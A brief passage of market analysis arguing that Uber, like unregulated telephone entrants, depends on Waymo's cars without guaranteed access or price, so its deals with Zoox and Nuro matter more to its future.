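Uber fails the test when it offers driverless rides in Waymo's cars. It is in much the same position as the telephone entrants, except that no regulator requires Waymo to share its cars or sets the price. Uber's agreements with Zoox, Nuro and others therefore matter more to its future than its current access to Waymo's cars.
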